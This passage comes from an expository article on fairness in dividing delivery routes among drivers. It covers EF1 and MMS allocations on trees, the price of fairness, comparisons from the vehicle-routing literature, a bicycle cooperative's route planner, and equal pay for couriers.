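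This is consistent with the fast algorithm for two agents on trees with equal edges. On those trees, a road a million edges long has a million houses, so the input is large. If lengths can differ, a single edge can have length 1,000,000, which takes only seven digits to write. Hosseini and colleagues note that their frontier algorithm extends to trees with unequal edges, with the sum of the edge lengths replacing m in its running time.

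The precision of the map therefore matters. Suppose 100 houses stand at the ends of separate roads, each at most 50 kilometres long. If the lengths are in whole kilometres, they add up to at most 5,000, and a list for two agents has at most 5,001 profiles. In millimetres, the sum can reach 5 billion. A planner who will accept a near-optimal answer can avoid this problem by using the polynomial method in *A Framework for Vehicle Routing Approximation Schemes in Trees* (Becker and Paul, 2018), which brings the longest trip within any chosen percentage of the minimum. But when edges differ in length, even an exact frontier can't settle whether EF1 and PO are compatible, because the difference-of-1 test needs equal edges.

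### Networks with loops

In a network with loops, finding the cost of even one bundle is a version of the travelling salesperson problem. It is NP-hard even when all edges have the same weight, because deciding whether a driver can visit every vertex exactly once before returning to the hub is NP-hard.

Drivers in the delivery model may pass the same house repeatedly, so classic methods can find a tour at most 50 percent longer than the shortest. Hosseini and colleagues say that the travelling salesperson problem is hard to approximate within any polynomial factor, but this is true of the version that forbids visiting a place twice.

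The hardness results for trees also apply to general networks, because every tree is a network. An EF1 allocation still exists, and the greedy procedure finds one if it is given the exact cost of each bundle. Giving every task to one agent is still SO, since that agent could make all the other agents' trips one after another. A leximin allocation also exists, and it is MMS and PO, because the proof requires only that the agents have identical costs and that the number of allocations is finite.

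The results that rely on branches or whole-number costs don't carry over to networks with cycles. Suppose the hub and four houses stand on a ring of five equal edges. One driver can serve all four houses by going around once, at a cost of 2.5, because the model halves the length of the trip. If two drivers each serve the two houses on their side of the hub, each has a cost of 2. Although the hub has two neighbours, the frontier algorithm can't solve the two sides separately and add their costs, because a driver who goes around the ring serves both. The proof of the difference-of-1 test doesn't apply either, because it requires whole-number costs.

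Hosseini and Schierreich think it is unclear how to define standards such as MMS on networks with loops. The definition still makes sense if a bundle's cost remains half the length of its shortest tour. But a driver checking whether an allocation meets the standard would have to solve a travelling salesperson problem just to find the shortest length of their own trip.

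## How much extra travel fairness costs

Hosseini and colleagues define the price of fairness as the lowest total among allocations that satisfy a fairness criterion, divided by the lowest total of any allocation. On a tree the lowest total is always m, so a price of 1.5 means that the drivers together travel 50% farther than necessary. Efficiency conditions can also raise the lowest total, but Hosseini and Schierreich show that non-wastefulness alone never does.

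On the seven-order tree, no socially optimal allocation meets the minimax share of 5. The leximin profile (5, 3) meets it with a total of 8, compared with the optimal total of 7, so the price of MMS is 8/7, or about 1.14.

The price of EF1 is 9/7, or about 1.29. With a total of 8, the two drivers would have exactly one edge in common. It would have to be h–b, because two drivers who share any edge farther along the main road also share h–b. One driver would then have d, e, f and g and the other at most a, b and c, as in the Pareto optimal allocations. No such division is EF1, so an EF1 allocation has a total of at least 9, which the bundles {e, f, g} and {a, b, c, d} achieve.

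Both prices fall as single houses appear next to the hub, each on its own edge:

| Orders (lowest total) | Lowest total with MMS | Price of MMS | Lowest total with EF1 | Price of EF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 1.14 | 9 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 9 | 1.13 | 9 | 1.13 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.11 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 11 | 1.10 |
| 11 | 11 | 1.00 | 11 | 1.00 |

The extra houses give the second driver work elsewhere, so the drivers can even out their trips without both entering the large branch.

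### The cheapest fair allocation

The MMS allocation with the least total travel is always Pareto optimal. If it were not, some other allocation would shorten one driver's trip without lengthening anyone else's. That allocation would also keep everyone within the minimax share, so it would be an MMS allocation with less total travel.

This argument fails for EF1 because shortening one driver's trip can create envy. In the EF1 allocation of the seven-order tree with the least total travel, giving d to the driver who already passes it would save an edge but violate EF1, so a planner who requires EF1 has to accept the extra travel.

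With two drivers, the price of MMS is also the price of leximin, because every allocation that is both MMS and PO is leximin optimal. With three drivers, leximin can require more travel than MMS. Suppose one branch is a road of six houses, and another has two houses in a row and then forks to two more houses. The minimax share is 6, because someone has to reach the end of the long road. One driver can take that road and another the whole second branch, at costs of (6, 4, 0), so MMS requires no extra travel. Under leximin, the third driver shares the second branch, which changes the costs to (6, 3, 3) and raises the total from 10 to 12.

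### The most expensive trees

Hosseini and colleagues prove upper limits on both prices for n agents and m orders:

price of MMS ≤ n(m − n + 1) / m

price of EF1 ≤ n(2m − n + 1) / (2m)

With ten agents and 100 orders, the limits are 9.1 and 9.55. Both approach n as the number of orders grows.

The limit for MMS follows from Pareto optimality. In a PO allocation, every agent with work serves at least one dead end. If all n agents work, the tree therefore has at least n dead ends, and only one agent crosses the last edge to each. The total is highest when there are exactly n dead ends and every agent crosses all of the other m − n edges. It is then

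n(m − n) + n = n(m − n + 1),

and dividing by m gives the limit. The formula is the same as the one for the worst non-wasteful allocation, and it has the same flaw. It can be too low if some agents stay at home, though this cannot happen when m is at least 2n − 2.

A shared trunk with n dead ends beyond it reaches the limit, because under MMS each agent travels the whole trunk to a different dead end. With seven orders and two agents, total travel under MMS is 12/7, or about 1.71, times the minimum.

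For EF1, we can count crossings by taking the tree apart from the outside. Remove a dead end together with its edge, then a dead end of the remaining tree, and so on. When the k-th edge comes off, the only orders that lie beyond it are the one at its end and some of the k − 1 already removed. At most k agents can have a reason to cross it, and there are only n agents in all. If there are at least as many orders as agents, the total is therefore at most

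1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) + n(m − n + 1) = nm − n(n − 1)/2.

Dividing by m gives the limit for EF1. But the argument never mentions EF1, so no allocation of any kind can cost more.

On the dead-end road, EF1 forces exactly this maximum. The last n houses must go to n different agents, who travel m, m − 1, and so on down to m − n + 1 edges. Two drivers on a road of 100 houses travel 199 edges in total, the most any division of that road can produce. MMS requires no extra travel there, because the minimax share is 100 and so one driver can make every delivery.

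### Random trees

Such trees are extreme, so Hosseini and colleagues also measured the price of MMS on random trees. They generated 1,000 trees of each size from 50 to 500 vertices, in steps of 50, and found the lowest-cost MMS allocation for two and three agents. They did not measure the price of EF1. Finding the lowest-cost allocation is NP-hard for both criteria, but their frontier algorithm can find the lowest-cost MMS allocation when there are few agents, because that allocation is Pareto optimal.

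| Agents | Median price, 50 vertices | Median price, 500 vertices | Upper limit, 500 vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1.19 | 1.05 | 1.996 |
| 3 | about 1.3 | 1.17 | 2.988 |

The medians fall steadily as the trees get larger, while the upper limits rise slightly. The extra travel itself still grows. For two agents, the median tree requires about 9 extra edges at 50 vertices and about 25 at 500, but the lowest total grows tenfold over that range.

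Hosseini and colleagues conclude that fairness adds negligible travel in most large trees, at least with few agents. This seems right for two agents, but three agents still travel 17 percent farther than necessary on the median tree with 500 vertices, which would matter to a delivery firm.

### When another driver sets out

A further experiment plotted the total cost of each profile on the Pareto frontier against the gap between its highest and lowest costs. The trees had 100 or 400 vertices for two and three agents, and 100 for four.

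For two agents and 400 vertices, the average total hardly changed while the gap was between 0 and 250. The total fell more steeply at larger gaps, where one agent does most of the work. A planner who has accepted a gap of 250 can therefore usually close it with little extra travel, and Hosseini and colleagues infer that partial fairness is rarely worth choosing. Individual trees varied a good deal from this pattern.

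With three agents, the total rose sharply when the gap fell to about half the size of the tree, because the third agent then had to start work. While that agent does no work, the gap equals the longest trip, which is at least m/2 because the other two agents must cover all m edges between them. For trees of 100 vertices, this minimum is 49.5, and the rise came at gaps between 55 and 60. For 400 vertices, it is 199.5, and the rise came between 210 and 240.

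With four agents on trees of 100 vertices, there were two rises, one at gaps between 55 and 60 and the other at gaps between 35 and 45. The 35 to 45 range starts just above 33, the smallest gap possible when three agents work and one stays idle. Most of the extra travel that fairness requires therefore comes from sending out more agents, rather than from evening out the trips of those already working.

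This makes the results sensitive to where the depot is. In a random tree, the hub is equally likely to be at any vertex, but many real depots are outside the area they serve. Suppose a road of 20 edges leads from the hub to a town with 80 edges of road, which four drivers can divide evenly. One driver could do everything in 100 edges, whereas MMS requires each of the four to travel 40, for a total of 160, so the price is 1.6. A random tree almost never begins with such a long approach road. It also has no loops, long stretches without deliveries or streets of different lengths.

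The model also has no limit on how much a van can carry. If each van in the example could hold only a quarter of the parcels, all four would have to drive to the town, and dividing the parcels equally would add no travel.

### Vehicle routing

Research on vehicle routing covers networks with loops, unequal distances and capacity limits. The standard problem is to minimise the total length of all routes. Its min-max version minimises the longest route, which is the aim behind MMS.

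*Min–Max vs. Min–Sum Vehicle Routing* (Bertazzi, Golden and Wang, 2015) compares the worst cases of plans that minimize the longest route (min-max) and plans that minimize total length (min-sum). With k vehicles, the longest route in the min-sum plan can be up to k times as long as in the min-max plan. The total length of the min-max plan can be up to k times the lowest possible total.

Both limits have short proofs. Let z be the total of the minimum-total plan and r the length of the longest route in the min-max plan. No route in the minimum-total plan is longer than z, so r is at most z. The min-max plan has at most k routes, none longer than r, so its total is at most kr and therefore at most kz. The longest route in the minimum-total plan is at most z, and z is at most the min-max plan's total, so that route is at most kr.

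This proof works for any map, so the worst case is at most k even with loops and unequal distances. Trees already approach this limit. However, if the number of vehicles is unlimited and each has a fixed capacity, neither ratio has an upper limit.

The worst-case increase is smaller when drivers spend much of their day serving customers. In conference slides, Bertazzi, Golden and Wang (2014) add a total service time T, which is the same for every plan. The total for the min-max plan is then at most kz − (k − 1)T, because only the travel time can grow, by up to a factor of k. If four drivers need at least 2 hours of driving and 6 hours of stops between them, the worst possible total is 14 hours rather than 32.

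The slides also show an ordinary case with two vehicles that can each carry two loads. The min-max plan is only 2.2 percent longer in total than the plan with the least total travel, and its longest route is 23.3 percent shorter. Bertazzi and colleagues conclude that the plan with the least total travel can be very poor at keeping the longest route short, but that a planner should adopt the min-max objective only with good reason.

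In *Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing Problems*, Matl, Hartl and Vidal (2016) solved 60 small problems exactly, each with 14 customers and two to five vehicles. In the plans with the least total travel, the longest tour was on average about twice as long as the shortest. Moving to the reasonable plan with the next-lowest total increased travel by about 2 percent and closed about 40 percent of the gap between the longest and shortest tours.

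Matl, Hartl and Vidal (2018) later added 70 larger problems, with 30 to 200 customers and 5 to 50 vehicles, in *Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing*. They used a heuristic, so the plans may not be the best possible. The heuristic usually found plans with nearly perfect balance and a total within 10 percent of the lowest, and sometimes within 5 percent.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the increases on random trees. In the small problems of the later study, Matl and colleagues set the capacities so that every plan had to use all five vehicles. Even the plan with the least total travel therefore included the travel needed to put every driver on the road. On the trees, the sharp increases come from adding that travel.

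The same is true of a different model in *The Multi-Stage Assignment Problem* (Vibulan J, Dhamal and Jain, 2025). Every agent must pass through a series of stages, like a product moving through a factory, and no two agents may use the same station. For two agents, the method starts with the pair of paths that has the lowest total cost. If the two paths' costs differ by more than 2M, where M is the largest weight of any edge, the agents swap the rest of their paths at about the point where half the gap has built up. The swap reduces the gap to at most 2M and adds at most 2M to the total cost. Since the total was already above 2M, it less than doubles.

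When journeys are long, an extra 2M is a small fraction of the total, so the price of fairness approaches 1. On the dead-end road, however, keeping the gap to 2 or less nearly doubles the total, whatever the road's length, because one driver could otherwise have stayed at home.

### Measures that reward longer trips

Many routing studies measure fairness by the range, the difference between the longest and shortest routes. A planner can reduce the range by shortening the longest route, but also by lengthening the shortest one. Matl and colleagues point out that workloads of (10, 9, 8, 7) are fairer by this measure than (5, 4, 2, 1), although every driver does more work.

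They found such plans in practice. The table shows four plans for one of their small problems with five vehicles.

| Plan | Tour lengths | Total | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97.15, 78.04, 68.96, 53.13, 43.17 | 340.45 | 53.98 |
| B | 83.04, 78.04, 68.96, 68.61, 43.17 | 341.83 | 39.87 |
| C | 75.48, 74.67, 74.60, 72.80, 72.21 | 369.76 | 3.27 |
| D | 81.90, 81.75, 81.45, 81.32, 81.28 | 407.69 | 0.62 |

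Plan A has the least total travel. Compared with A, Plan B shortens the longest tour by 15 percent and adds only 0.4 percent to the total, while Plan C shortens the longest tour by 22 percent and adds 8.6 percent. Plan D has the smallest difference between the longest and shortest tours, but every driver travels farther than in Plan C.

Adding the total as a second objective doesn't solve the problem. A planner who minimises both the total and the range would still count D as an acceptable compromise, since no plan with a lower total has so small a range. Matl and colleagues prove that the problem cannot arise with a monotonic measure, meaning one that never improves when some trips get longer and none gets shorter. The longest route and leximin are monotonic, but the range, the standard deviation and the Gini coefficient (a common measure of income inequality) are not. With these three and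 one similar measure, at most 18 percent of the efficient plans in the 60 small problems consisted entirely of shortest tours through the assigned stops.

One remedy is to require every driver to take the shortest route through their stops. *Enforcing TSP-Optimality in Fair Vehicle Routing by Cutting Planes* (van Rossum, Chen and Lodi, 2026) gives a two-vehicle example where the smallest range is 227 under this rule, but 87 if a needlessly long route is allowed. The paper's algorithm excludes any sequence of stops that a driver could shorten by reordering them.

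They tested it on 180 problems with five vehicles and up to 25 customers, and capped the total distance at 101, 105 or 110 percent of the minimum. With 25 customers, the smallest average range fell from about 1,600 at the 101 percent cap to 1,175 at 105 percent and about 775 at 110 percent. With 15 customers, it fell from about 1,765 to 1,000. So allowing 10 percent extra distance instead of 1 percent roughly halved the range, even without artificial detours.

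A division of the stops can still be wasteful when every driver takes the shortest route. In the seven-order tree, the wasteful envy-free allocation with costs (5, 5) has a range of 0, even though both drivers take the shortest route through their own orders. A cap on the total limits this waste but does not prevent it. Hosseini and colleagues avoid it in their plots by measuring the gap only for Pareto optimal allocations.

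The difficulty disappears if the planner balances something with a fixed total, such as parcels or stops, because one driver can then have less only if another has more. But drivers with the same number of stops may travel different distances. On a dead-end road with 100 houses, one driver could serve the nearer 50 and the other the farther 50, and the second would travel twice as far. In a 2018 study, Matl and colleagues found that plans that balanced distance, load or stops well often balanced the other two poorly.

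### A bicycle cooperative

Señoritas Courier is a bicycle delivery cooperative of cis women and trans people in São Paulo. *Development of a Bio-Inspired Routing Algorithm According to Values of Solidarity* (Gonçalves, Cruz and Attux, 2026) describes a route-planning program that the cooperative's members worked on with researchers. Each rider starts from home, collects parcels at a common pickup point, delivers them and rides home. Riders have individual limits on weight, volume and distance.

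The program is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate plans and keeps the better ones. Gonçalves and colleagues compared three methods of scoring the plans on a real job with two riders and nine addresses, running the program 1,000 times with each scoring method.

| What the score counts | Average total distance | Average delivery distance | Runs that broke a limit | Average standard deviation between riders |
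|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 62.10 km | 31.44 km | 41.2% | 7.92 km |
| Distance and riders' limits | 68.66 km | 33.03 km | 0% | 2.40 km |
| Distance, limits and balance | 72.72 km | 36.32 km | 0% | 0.81 km |

The total includes the riders' trips to and from home, but the delivery distance and the standard deviation do not. For two riders, the standard deviation as the paper defines it is half the gap between their distances. The average gap therefore fell from about 16 km to 5 km and then to less than 2 km.

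Compared with plans that respect the riders' limits, balance added about 6 percent to the total distance and 10 percent to the delivery distance. The balanced plans are 17 percent longer in total than the plans that count only distance, but most of that difference comes from respecting the limits, since many of the shorter plans were impossible for the riders to carry out.

These figures only roughly estimate the extra travel that fairness requires, because they come from one job and a method that does not guarantee the best plan. Real riders had to do that job, though, and the cooperative's members judged the resulting routes satisfactory.

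*RideSkill* (2026) tests a system for assigning passengers to vehicles in simulated ride-sharing. One setting controls how strongly the system favours equal treatment of the vehicles. The paper reports that raising this setting reduced differences between vehicles with little loss of overall performance. The setting helped less when the system could also send empty vehicles to new areas, because this had already made the outcomes more equal.

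### Equal travel and equal pay

Señoritas Courier pays its riders by distance, so balancing their routes also balances their income. The rider with the shortest route earns the least, whereas the delivery model treats the driver with the longest route as the worst off.

The difference can reverse the choice of allocation. Suppose the two drivers on the seven-order tree earn a fixed amount per edge, and the planner applies leximin to their income. This means raising the lowest income as far as possible and then the next. Both drivers can cross h–b, b–d, d–e and e–f, but only one can have a reason to cross each of the other three edges, so the total is at most 11. The best profile is (6, 5), which wastes as much travel as any allocation of this tree can. The cooperative's scoring rule discourages such plans by counting total distance as well as balance.

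When drivers are paid per parcel, their income doesn't depend on how far they travel. If one driver on the 100-house dead-end road serves only house 99 and a second serves the rest, they travel almost equally far, but the second earns 99 times as much.

Gupta and colleagues aimed for equal hourly pay in food delivery. They simulated assigning orders to couriers, using six days of data from three Indian cities. Under an algorithm that minimises delivery time, the top tenth of couriers earned half of all pay, and the bottom 60 percent earned a tenth. The high earners worked in areas with more orders, and differences in working hours did not explain the gap.

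The FairFoody algorithm favours couriers whose hourly income so far is low, provided they are near enough to the restaurant. It assumes that couriers earn money while they drive or wait for food, but not while they wait for an order. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same, fell from between 0.51 and 0.56 to between 0.035 and 0.047. The average delivery, which had taken about 15 or 16 minutes, took only 0.1 to 0.2 minutes longer.

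This shows that fairer pay need not inconvenience customers much, but the study did not measure total distance, so it does not show how much farther couriers travelled. A courier can ride to the restaurant while the kitchen prepares the food, which took between 8 and 10 minutes on average, so sending someone from farther away often adds distance without delaying the order.

Some firms balance working time instead. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (2026) describes a parcel company that gives each courier an exclusive area with about eight hours of work a day. Working time includes stops and driving, so couriers with compact areas can make more deliveries and drive less than those with scattered areas. Exclusive areas also keep couriers from driving the same streets, except perhaps the road from the delivery centre.
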